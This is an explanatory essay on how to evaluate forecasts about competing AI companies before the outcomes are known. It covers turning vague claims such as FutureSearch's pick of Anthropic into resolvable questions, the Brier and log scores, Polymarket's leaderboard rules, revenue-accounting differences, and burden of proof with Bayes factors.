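# Judging confident forecasts about competing AI companies before their outcomes are known: burden of proof, track records and disclosure

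## What forecasts about competing AI companies claim, and how forecasts are scored

A forecast is a statement about a future outcome, with or without a stated probability. A few companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people forecast which of them will lead in a year, how far the others will trail, what each will earn and when its next model will appear. Investors, customers and governments have to act on these forecasts before anyone knows whether they are true. Judging a forecast in the meantime involves establishing exactly what it claims and applying statistical methods, many of which meteorologists developed for forecasts of rain.

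In January 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts and sells an AI forecasting tool, published a typical example. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks five companies on five factors and picks Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as number one "in AI, broadly construed" at the end of 2026. The timing follows from a remark that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had "just" raised $20 billion, a sum that xAI (2026) announced on 6 January. These are the ranks, with 1 as the best:

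| Company | Model quality | Data | Computing power | Talent | Automation of research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google ranks first on the plain average. FutureSearch chose Anthropic because it gives more weight to talent and the automation of research. It expects the winner to be the company whose AI most speeds up that company's own research, and it thought Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was already speeding up Anthropic's. It called the top three "effectively tied" on model quality and gave Google and OpenAI "perhaps a tied second place" overall.

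The forecast gives a date, a list of rivals and reasons that a reader can dispute. It doesn't give a probability, and a "pick" from a field of five could mean 30% or 90%. It also doesn't give a measure of "first", beyond FutureSearch's explanation that the word refers to the quality of the AI systems and not business success. FutureSearch's later article *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* already counts the pick as a success and mentions that the author tracked Anthropic's financials during its rise, which is evidence about the business. The January article also refers to "accurately forecasting frontier lab outcomes since mid-2024" (frontier labs are the companies with the most advanced models), but doesn't point to any scored forecasts.

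### The kinds of claim

The pick of Anthropic is a claim about which company leads. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, contains several more such claims from Musk. He said that xAI's Grok 4.7 was roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 5.0, that Grok 4.9 might reach the level of the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything then in existence. He did not specify a measure for any of these claims.

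Other claims estimate how far one competitor trails another, usually in months. In October 2026, *Leading AI companies*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported that the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) scored as high on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI measured an existing lag, while Logan Graham, who heads an Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, forecast one. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), he estimated in April that competitors could match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview within six to eighteen months. Anthropic had given that model to only about 40 organisations, so anyone scoring the estimate must first decide whether a rival's unreleased model counts.

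Revenue forecasts have a natural unit, dollars. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Forecasts go out of date quickly in a market growing this fast. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) dates from when OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $8 billion. In June 2026, when the figure was about $25 billion, FutureSearch marked the forecast as superseded and, to its credit, kept the old text online. Forecasts of a company's valuation, or of the capital it will raise, are of the same kind.

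Some forecasts give dates. Musk had said that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week, IT之家 reported. Other claims are about the pace of AI progress and not about any particular company, but forecasts about companies often rely on them, as FutureSearch's does. The best-known recent ones accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. They concern when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. FutureSearch, which contributed to those forecasts, moved its date from 2032 to 2031 in April 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, brought theirs forward by about a year and a half. One reason was that the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete as measured by the evaluation group METR, was doubling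 every four months instead of every five and a half.

### Why nobody can check them yet

Some of these claims are not due yet. FutureSearch's pick is for the end of 2026, and Graham's window stays open until October 2027. If the date is the only obstacle to scoring a claim, waiting is enough, but removing any other obstacle takes more than waiting.

A vague claim is hard to score even after its due date. FutureSearch's pick will be due on 1 January 2027, and "broadly construed" will be as unclear then as it was a year before. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini noticed that people with confident opinions about AI readily say machines can't reason, but avoid predicting that no machine will ever win at the board game Go, since a single match can refute that. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked such people for refutable predictions with probabilities attached.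 A vague claim needs to be rewritten more precisely, preferably before the outcome is in sight. FutureSearch was more precise in its article on newer AI start-ups, which defines a "frontier model" as one in the top five on a recognised index or, for companies that release nothing, one that reporting and independent experts credibly establish as being of that class. For the start-up Safe Superintelligence, the article gives a median date of April 2031, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. People could still disagree about which index is "recognised", but this definition leaves much less room for dispute.

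Claims about private facts are harder to classify. In June 2024 FutureSearch estimated that ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan of OpenAI's chatbot, had 7.7 million subscribers, and that the more expensive Teams and Enterprise plans had 900,000 and 1.2 million. Outsiders had no way to check until September, when the news outlet The Information reported a leaked email in which an OpenAI executive claimed more than 10 million Plus subscribers and 1 million on the higher-priced plans. FutureSearch graded its own estimates in *OpenAI's Financials*, calling the Plus figure accurate, the Teams figure far too high (the true number was probably near 100,000) and the Enterprise figure probably too high. This self-assessment is candid, and it is the closest thing to a graded record behind the words "since mid-2024". But it tests estimates of existing facts, not forecasts, and 7.7 million in June is consistent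 with 10 million in September only if Plus grew a good deal in between. Outsiders can eventually check private facts if somebody leaks them or a company has to publish its accounts, but they may never be able to do so for a company that releases no product.

A conditional claim may never be scored either. FutureSearch wrote that if Colossus, xAI's computing cluster, "delivers", xAI could surpass Google in its ability to train large models. If Colossus disappoints, that claim can't be tested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* raises another problem, about betting markets on conditional questions. People who ask what will happen if a company takes some step usually want to know what the step would cause. No wording of the settlement rule captures that, because the companies that take the step may differ from the rest in other ways that matter more.

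Clear measures can disagree with one another, which is a separate problem from vagueness. In January FutureSearch ranked xAI fourth of five on model quality. In March xAI stood second on the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the scores: Anthropic 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494, OpenAI 1,481. By the formula used for chess ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time, which is a weak basis for calling any company the leader. In August, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reported a tie on another index, which measures how well models use tools and carry out long tasks. Waiting can make the problem worse because indexes change. A model from the start-up Thinking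 Machines scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index at its debut and, as FutureSearch notes, would score about 25 now that the index has been rescaled. Only agreeing in advance on one version of one measure removes the dispute.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability that a certain company will top a certain ranking on a certain day. If the company fails to do so, that alone doesn't make the forecaster wrong, since events with a probability of 70% should fail to happen three times in ten. Testing the forecaster therefore requires a set of forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call forecasts calibrated if events given a probability *p* happen in a share *p* of cases.

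A forecaster can be calibrated but lack discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If exactly one of five companies leads each year, a forecaster who gives every company a 20% chance every year is calibrated, because exactly one in five of those forecasts comes true. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of weather that alternates strictly between rain and no rain. A forecaster who announces 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry day is calibrated, and so is one who announces 50% every day, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart also recall a surprising 1998 theorem that a forecaster who follows the right procedure is guaranteed to end up calibrated whatever the weather does.

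Counting correct forecasts is no better. Astral Codex Ten points out that a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

### The Brier score and the log score

The usual remedy is a score that depends on calibration and discrimination together. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $x_i$, where $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

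$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 90% scores $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$ if the event doesn't happen and 0.01 if it does. A forecast of 60% scores 0.36 if the event doesn't happen and 0.16 if it does. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

FutureSearch's pick has no Brier score because it has no probability $p$ to put into the formula. If Anthropic does not finish first, a reader who takes "my pick" to mean 35% would score it at 0.12, and one who takes it to mean 80% would score it at 0.64.

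Foster and Hart show that the score is the sum of two parts, calibration and refinement. Both are calculated by grouping forecasts with the same stated probability into bins. Calibration is the average squared gap between each bin's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened. Refinement is the average variance of outcomes within the bins, which is low when most outcomes in each bin are the same. If it rained on 40% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, changing those forecasts to 40% would lower their average score by $0.3^2 = 0.09$ without any new knowledge of the weather. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day scores 0.25, all from refinement, so relabelling the forecasts can't improve the score.

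Scores also depend on how difficult the questions are. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) isolates a term $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of events that happened. A forecaster who stated $f$ every time would get this score, which is 0.09 where it rains one day in ten and 0.25 where it rains every other day. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions.

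Different versions of the Brier score add to the confusion. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses one that runs from 0 to 2, on which a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over *C* possible answers scores $(C-1)/C$. A forecaster who gives each of five companies a 20 per cent chance so scores 0.8 on that scale, but 0.16 if one treats the companies as five yes-or-no questions and averages the scores. One therefore needs to know the scale and the questions to interpret a Brier score.

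The log score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and takes its negative logarithm:

$$L = -\ln(\text{probability given to the actual outcome})$$

The two scores part company over extreme forecasts:

| Stated probability | Brier score if the event fails | Log score if the event fails |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
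| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% adds about a fifth to the Brier penalty if the event doesn't happen, and doubles the log penalty. Whether the log score's harsher penalty is right depends on taste or on what is at stake. The log penalty is infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to something that then happens. MacKay defends this by comparing the forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, found it unacceptable to treat a zero probability for a very improbable event as "an unforgivable sin". In a solar flare forecasting contest that the same paper analyses, the Korean Space Weather Agency came third of four on the Brier score and last on the log score, with an average log score of infinity. Of the two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment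 Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

When a question has more than two possible answers, as "which company will lead?" does, the Brier and log scores can rank even moderate forecasts differently. MacKay imagines a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster had given 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and a second had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The first gets the better Brier score, because the second gave the draw so high a probability, but the second gets the better log score.

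### Why honest reports score best

Brier's aim in 1950, as Waghmare and Ziegel recount, was a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, identifies $q(1-q)$ as the lowest expected score available, and the forecaster cannot change it. The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for stating a probability $p$ that differs from one's belief $q$, and it is zero only when the two match. Somebody who believes 60% and says 60% expects to score 0.24, while saying 90% to sound more decisive raises that to 0.33. The expected log score is also lowest only when forecasters state what they believe, and statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper. With the same 60% belief, the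 expected log score is 0.67 for saying 60% and 0.98 for saying 90%.

Some scores that look sensible reward forecasters for overstating their certainty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $p$ and the outcome, rather than the squared difference, a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

The guarantee also depends on how the score turns into a reward. MacKay warns against prizes that go only to the winner, because a forecaster in second place near the end of a tournament does better to gamble, for example by reporting 100% for an outcome they believe is 55% likely. When MacKay was leading a departmental football forecasting tournament with a few games left, MacKay submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones to avoid losing. A commentator on AI companies whose bold successes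 the public remembers and whose misses it forgets is in much the same position as the forecaster in second place, and has a reason to sound certain about an outcome they believe is only 55% likely.

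## Turning the claim into a question with a definite answer

A forecast can be checked once somebody has written its resolution criteria, the rules that fix in advance how it will be settled. The criteria must name a quantity (a rank, a test score, a sum in dollars), the source that publishes it, and the day and hour at which somebody will read it. They must also say what happens if there is a tie, if the source is offline at that hour, or if the publisher has changed or abandoned the measure by then. Problems like these arose on AI leaderboards in the autumn of 2026, when an index was rebuilt, a table went missing and a tie occurred near the top, all within five weeks.

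### One claim, three questions

FutureSearch's pick of Anthropic as first "in AI, broadly construed" at the end of 2026 could become any of these questions:

- Which company's model will rank first on Arena's text leaderboard, with style control off, at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026? If two companies tie on rank, the higher unrounded score wins. If the board is offline, the first reading after its return counts.
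- Which company's model will have the highest score on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the same hour? Each model counts at its best-scoring effort setting, and only if any customer can buy access to it. Companies with equal published scores share first place. If Artificial Analysis has replaced version 5 by then, its last published scores for that version count.
- Which company will have the highest annualised revenue for December 2026, counting only its own share of sales made through cloud partners, according to figures published by 31 March 2027? If no figures on that basis appear in time, the question is void.

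The index question mentions effort settings, which control how much computation a model uses to answer, because they greatly affect scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced version 5 of its index in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 at its maximum setting. At its low setting it scored 35, just below Claude Haiku 5.5 at full effort.

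The condition about access mattered within a day. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but Google was still rolling it out to selected users. Google therefore led among all tested models that day, while Anthropic led among those on general sale.

FutureSearch did not use "first" to refer to revenue, but an investor who hears that a company will be first may well be thinking of money.

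### Who was first in November 2026

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the Arena boards, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the text board for 23–29 November, with 1527 points. Meta's best model was fourth, and Anthropic's best was fifth with 1507. Anthropic led by a wide margin on Arena's separate board for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools).

Anthropic had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Claude Fable 5.2 65 points, the highest score among 74 models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second on its release in mid-November, five points above its predecessor, which puts it at about 62. Before these two models came out, OpenAI led on another composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra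 leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on that index and Claude Fable 5.1 164.

The revenue comparison uses September figures, and the answer depends on the accounting. At the start of that month, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue would exceed $65 billion this year and that OpenAI's was on track to exceed $40 billion. Axios and other outlets then reported $70 billion for OpenAI. A correction followed in October, when Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* reported that OpenAI had told investors its September figure was almost $50 billion.

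The $20 billion difference in OpenAI's reported revenue came from accounting methods rather than lost business. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an Anthropic service and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic can report $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, so it would report $80 of revenue on such a sale. Both companies have $80 left. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, which consider who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors had wanted a like-for-like comparison.

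| Measure | Date of reading | First | Next company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 23–29 November | Google, 1527 | Meta, 1512 |
| Arena, agents | 23–29 November | Anthropic, 27.4% | Google, 18.3% |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | November | Anthropic, 65 | OpenAI, about 62 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | before the November releases | OpenAI, 166 | Anthropic, 164 |
| Annualised revenue, each company's own method | September | Anthropic, over $65 billion | OpenAI, almost $50 billion |
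| Annualised revenue, both by Anthropic's method | September | unclear: OpenAI, $70 billion | Anthropic, over $65 billion |

Anthropic comes first on the index and on revenue as the companies themselves count it, but Google comes first on Arena's text board. Someone who waits until January to choose a measure can find one to suit Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which is the best reason to choose it now.

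Someone who forecast in the summer that OpenAI would pass $60 billion by September would have looked right in September and wrong in October. Requiring two independent news reports, a common safeguard in resolution criteria, would not have helped, because several outlets carried the $70 billion figure and it came from the same information for investors. Defining revenue in the question itself does help. The dispute also bears on Epoch AI's combined figure of $105 billion for the two companies in August. That figure equals the sum of the $65 billion and the $40 billion that Axios reported, and if those were the inputs, the total mixes two ways of counting revenue.

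The date matters as much as the measure because the lead can change within days. IT之家 reported that Anthropic led Arena's text board in the first week of September with 1507 points. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September with 1509, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon overtook it four days later with 1525. Good Judgment Open asked which organisation would be first on 13 November 2026. The answer was Google, but it would have been Anthropic if the site had picked 29 September. First place on the Artificial Analysis index also passed from Anthropic to Google on 28 October and returned to Anthropic by 17 November.

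### Polymarket's rules, line by line

The betting site Polymarket has had to define "best AI model" precisely enough to pay out bets on it. In its market *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the winner is the company that owns the highest-ranked model on Arena's text leaderboard. Nothing else counts, so a bettor who is certain that Anthropic has the best programming model, and is right, can still lose.

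Polymarket will check the board at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. A model released that afternoon can't win, and one released on the 30th may not be listed in time, because Arena adds a new model only after it has gathered enough votes. That can take just a few days. Google's Gemini 4 Neon appeared on 19 November and was third on the board for the week that ended on the 22nd. Small differences in timing also affect the scores. For that same week, IT之家 gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1527 points and 杨 gives it 1528.

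The market's rules require the leaderboard to have style control off. Style control is Arena's statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. With it on, the scores estimate how people would have voted if the answers had looked alike. With it off, a model benefits from any preference voters have for longer answers, headings and lists. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces the rules for a similar market a year earlier, which Google won, and those rules had style control on. Two people who bet on "the best AI model" in different Polymarket markets may therefore be betting on different tables. IT之家 doesn't state which setting its figures use, so Google's 20-point lead over Anthropic may differ on the table that Polymarket will use.

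Models are ordered by rank and then by score, but the winner would probably be the same if only score counted. Arena has in the past given a model a rank of one plus the number of models that are clearly better than it, allowing for the margins of error, so several models could share first place. On the late November figures, Gemini 4 Carbon's range is 1517 to 1537 and that of Meta's Muse Wonder is 1506 to 1518. Because these ranges overlap, Meta would have tied with Google for first. The model with the highest score always ranks first under this method, because no other model can be clearly better than it, and it then wins the tie-break on score. Putting rank ahead of score would change the winner only if Arena began to rank models in some other way.

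Under its 2026 rules, Polymarket breaks a tie in the published scores by comparing the unrounded scores and, if those are also equal, by the alphabetical order of the company names. Anthropic would win an alphabetical tiebreak against Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, but the unrounded scores will almost never be equal. The 2025 rules went straight from the score to the alphabet, so company names could easily have decided the winner. In the last week of November, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder tied for third place with 1512 points. If they had tied for first, the 2025 rules, applied to the published scores, would have given the win to Google, while the 2026 rules would have used the unrounded scores. Good Judgment Open breaks ties by number of votes, so Meta would have won there, because Muse Wonder had 17,102 votes and Neon had 5,611.

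Good Judgment Open also excluded models that Arena marks as "Preliminary" from its question about the May 2026 leaderboard. Polymarket has no such exclusion, so a company that released a strong model just after Christmas could win there with a provisional score that would not count under Good Judgment Open's rules.

Mergers and name changes can make it unclear which company owns a model. IT之家 already lists the maker of the Grok models as SpaceXAI, while Polymarket's rules still use the name xAI. Nobody would seriously dispute a payout over that difference, but they could if two companies on the list merged.

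If the leaderboard is down at noon on 31 December, the market stays open until it returns, and the first reading after that counts, which can include models released in the meantime. Tables do go missing. IT之家 had to leave out the coding board for 16–22 November because Arena's data arrived without it. If the leaderboard disappears for good, Polymarket will use "another resolution source", which it doesn't name, though doing so now would take only one sentence. On the November standings, Anthropic would have won under the Artificial Analysis index and Google under Arena's own last table.

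### When the measure changes or disappears

Publishers often have good reasons to change their tests, but the changes can ruin a long-running question. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points below Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Eight weeks later, on version 5 of the index, GPT-6 Astra came second overall and Fable 5.1 wasn't in the top three. The two models switched order because the tests had changed. Artificial Analysis had added two tests, upgraded three, removed three and reset the weights to a quarter each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

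Artificial Analysis had also made an interim change on 4 September. It said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but that the field was moving too fast to wait any longer (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Old tests become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models, and AI companies can tune their models to public tests. If someone asked in January who would lead "the Artificial Analysis index" in December, the answer would therefore depend partly on which tests Artificial Analysis chose in between, even if the person hadn't intended that.

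Such changes affect claims about how far a rival trails even more. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model went from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. Since October, Artificial Analysis has also published a Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale and suits this kind of question better.

A gap in months is steadier than a gap in points, provided the question specifies the companies and the measure. When the *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions, it graded a "0–2 month lead" without naming the leading company. That omission would matter in the autumn 2026 figures, where the leader depends on the measure. Google reached 1525 on Arena on 1 October, and at the end of November no Anthropic model had come near that score, so Google was at least two months ahead. On the Artificial Analysis index, Google passed Claude Opus 5.5's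 September score with a model released a month later, so Anthropic was a month ahead. A checkable version would be "How many days after company A first releases a model that reaches a given score will company B do so?"

Sometimes a forecast misses because the question gave forecasters wrong information. AI Digest's 2025 survey of AI forecasts gave respondents an outdated baseline for the AI companies' revenue. Suppose revenue is really $7 billion but the question gives it as $5 billion, and a respondent correctly expects it to triple. The respondent forecasts $15 billion, the outcome is $21 billion, and the forecast looks far too low even though it was right about growth. Some respondents will have checked the figure and others won't, so the answers mix expectations about the future with knowledge of current revenue. Giving a date and source for the baseline makes the mistake easier to catch,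 and asking for a growth rate as well as a total shows whether a respondent got the growth or the baseline wrong.

OpenAI's safety framework used to include a risk category for persuasion, meaning a model's power to change what people believe, but the company dropped the category while a forecasting question about it was open. There are several ways to settle a question like that, and none is neutral. Resolving it as "no" because OpenAI never announced the rating rewards people who gave a low probability for different reasons. Using the last published rating favours whoever expected no change. A substitute, such as an outside evaluator's rating, may have a different threshold. Cancelling the question is usually fairest if nobody wrote a rule beforehand, but it can remove the most important questions from a forecaster's record, since a company might drop a category because its models were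 getting close to the limit.

### Leaving the answer to experts

Some claims can't be matched to a published number, even approximately. In a series of surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asks about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Definitions of it differ and no leaderboard tracks it, so experts will vote later to resolve the question, and forecasters predict what those experts will conclude.

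FutureSearch's pick would suit this method. One could ask thirty named researchers in January 2027 which company had the best AI systems on 31 December, and let them weigh programming, conversation and scientific work as they see fit. The criteria would have to specify who votes, whether the companies' employees and shareholders may take part, how many votes make the result valid, and whether the winner needs a majority or only more votes than anyone else. If twelve vote for Anthropic, ten for Google and eight for OpenAI, Anthropic wins only if a majority isn't required.

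The wording also needs care, because a company's expected share of the vote is different from its probability of winning. Suppose every forecaster is sure that the thirty votes will split as above. They would all answer 40% if asked what share of the experts will choose Anthropic, and 100% if asked how likely Anthropic is to receive the most votes. A newspaper that reported the first answer as "a 40% chance that Anthropic will be judged the leader" would badly misrepresent their beliefs.

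Unlike a leaderboard, a vote depends on the experts' standards, which can change. Experts who in 2026 would call a certain ability general intelligence may take it for granted by 2030 and ask for more. They also read the same leaderboards and news as everyone else, and may repeat the prevailing opinion. Having them vote on a written description of the outcome, fixed when the question opens, limits how far their standards can shift but brings back some of the problems with definitions that the vote was meant to avoid.

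### Whether precise questions miss the point

A serious objection to all of this is that the precise question is seldom the one people care about. IT之家 notes with its tables that Arena's votes reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability, so a forecaster could be right about everything important and still lose on Arena by three points. The Artificial Analysis index is broader, but it depends on a choice of nine tests and their weights, and six different models led at least one of the nine when version 5 came out. FutureSearch expected AI that speeds up a company's research to decide the race, but that AI may be a model the company hasn't released, which no public leaderboard would include.

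The objection is correct about any single question but much weaker against a group of them. A reader who wants to test "first in the quality of its AI systems" can decide in advance that the Artificial Analysis index counts for half, Arena's text board for a quarter and its agent board for a quarter. On the November readings, Anthropic would get $0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75$ and Google 0.25. Another reader might give the text board half and the other two a quarter each, which gives both companies 0.5. The two readers disagree on a definite point, which is how much the preferences of ordinary users should count. The same weights work for probabilities. If a forecaster gives Anthropic 60% on the index, 20% on the text board and 70% on the agent board, Anthropic's expected total under the first reader's weights is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.525$.

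A further question, even a rough one, can cover what the numbers leave out. One example is whether an outside evaluator with access to the companies will report by a certain date that Anthropic's research is speeding up more than its rivals'. If Anthropic comes first on all of these questions, FutureSearch's claim was right on almost any reading. If the answers split as they did in November, the claim was right in some senses and wrong in others, and a forecaster who counts it as a plain success has chosen which senses matter after seeing the results. The questions overlap, though. A single strong model released in December could top the index and both Arena boards, so three correct answers of this kind are much weaker evidence of skill than three correct forecasts about unrelated events.

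## Who has to prove what, and which probability to start from

People who disagree about a forecast often argue about who has to prove it. One says that Anthropic will lead and asks the other for a reason to doubt it. The other replies that whoever makes a claim should defend it. Lawyers call this duty the burden of proof and have the most detailed rules for assigning it. Statisticians can calculate how much evidence is needed to meet it, given a starting probability and the harm that would come from being wrong.

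### Burdens in court and in conversation

"Burden of proof" can mean three things, as the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Fabrizio Macagno explain in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010). The burden of persuasion is the duty to prove a particular proposition to a particular standard. The law assigns it before a trial begins, and it stays with the same party until the end. The burden of production is the duty to offer evidence on one issue. A party that offers none can lose on that issue without the jury considering it. The tactical burden, which is not a legal duty, falls on whoever would lose if the argument stopped at that moment, so it can move with each new piece of evidence.

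Legal standards of proof range from a scintilla of evidence to proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require. Most civil cases need only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that one side's case is more convincing than the other's. A few need "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between preponderance and reasonable doubt.

The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore applied the idea to an investment. A wants M to put money into A's property, and B advises against it. M will invest only if convinced that the property will be profitable. If M stays undecided, B gets the desired result even without arguing, so the burden is on A. In Walton and Macagno's continuation of the example, A cites a town planner who expects property values to rise, B objects that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A answers that many other experts agree. The tactical burden shifts with each reply,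 while the burden of persuasion stays with A.

A reader deciding whether to build a product on Anthropic's models is in M's position. FutureSearch has met its burden of production because it published its ranks and its reasons for weighting them as it did. Whether it has met its burden of persuasion depends on the standard the reader sets.

### How a starting probability and two costs set the burden

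The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford objected in 2007 that argumentation theorists had borrowed the burden of proof from law too hastily. A court has to reach a decision, so it needs a threshold that the evidence must meet. People discussing a claim often want only to know how strongly to believe it, which requires no threshold. Walton and Macagno reply that nobody can tell whether an argument is relevant or fallacious without knowing what the discussion is meant to prove and to what standard. Hahn and Oaksford's distinction is more useful for forecasts, because one person may use a forecast to form a belief and another may use the same forecast to decide what to buy.

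Where there is a decision to make, the line depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, describes the strictness of a legal standard as a way of dividing errors between wrongly holding people liable and wrongly letting them off. It notes that doctors face a similar choice when they select treatments on the strength of test results. Suppose that acting on a forecast that turns out false costs $a$, and failing to act on one that turns out true costs $b$. If the forecast has probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)a$ and not acting has an expected cost of $pb$. Acting is therefore cheaper when

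$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{a}{b}$$

The left-hand side is the odds that the forecast will come true. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold probability is 50%, which resembles the preponderance standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%.

Evidence changes the odds by multiplication. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and the new odds are the old odds times the Bayes factor. Someone who starts from probability $p_0$ therefore needs evidence with a Bayes factor of at least

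$$K = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

before acting. The burden is heavy if the claim started out improbable or if acting on it wrongly would be expensive.

The same reasoning explains when a lack of evidence is itself evidence. Textbooks treat "nobody has shown that it's true, so it's false" as a fallacy, but scientists often draw conclusions from negative results. Bayindir and colleagues at Cardiff University presented experimental evidence for a Bayesian explanation of this discrepancy, in which a negative result is informative if a search would probably have found the thing if it existed. The absence of a company's new model from the Arena leaderboard on the morning a question closes is strong evidence that the model won't win. A lack of rumours about that model ten months earlier is hardly any evidence, because companies try to keep such things secret.

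### From 13% to 80%

A starting probability for Anthropic comes from Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), the question about Arena's text leaderboard on 13 November 2026. In January the crowd gave Google 41%, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14%, Anthropic 13%, a Chinese organisation 10% and anyone else 2%. FutureSearch used "first" in a broader sense and forecast for a date seven weeks later, so the 13% is a starting point only for the Arena version of its claim.

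A probability of 13% corresponds to odds of $13/87 = 0.149$, and 80% corresponds to odds of 4. Moving from 13% to 80% takes a Bayes factor of $4/0.149$, or about 27. Moving from 13% to 50%, where the odds are 1, takes a factor of about 7.

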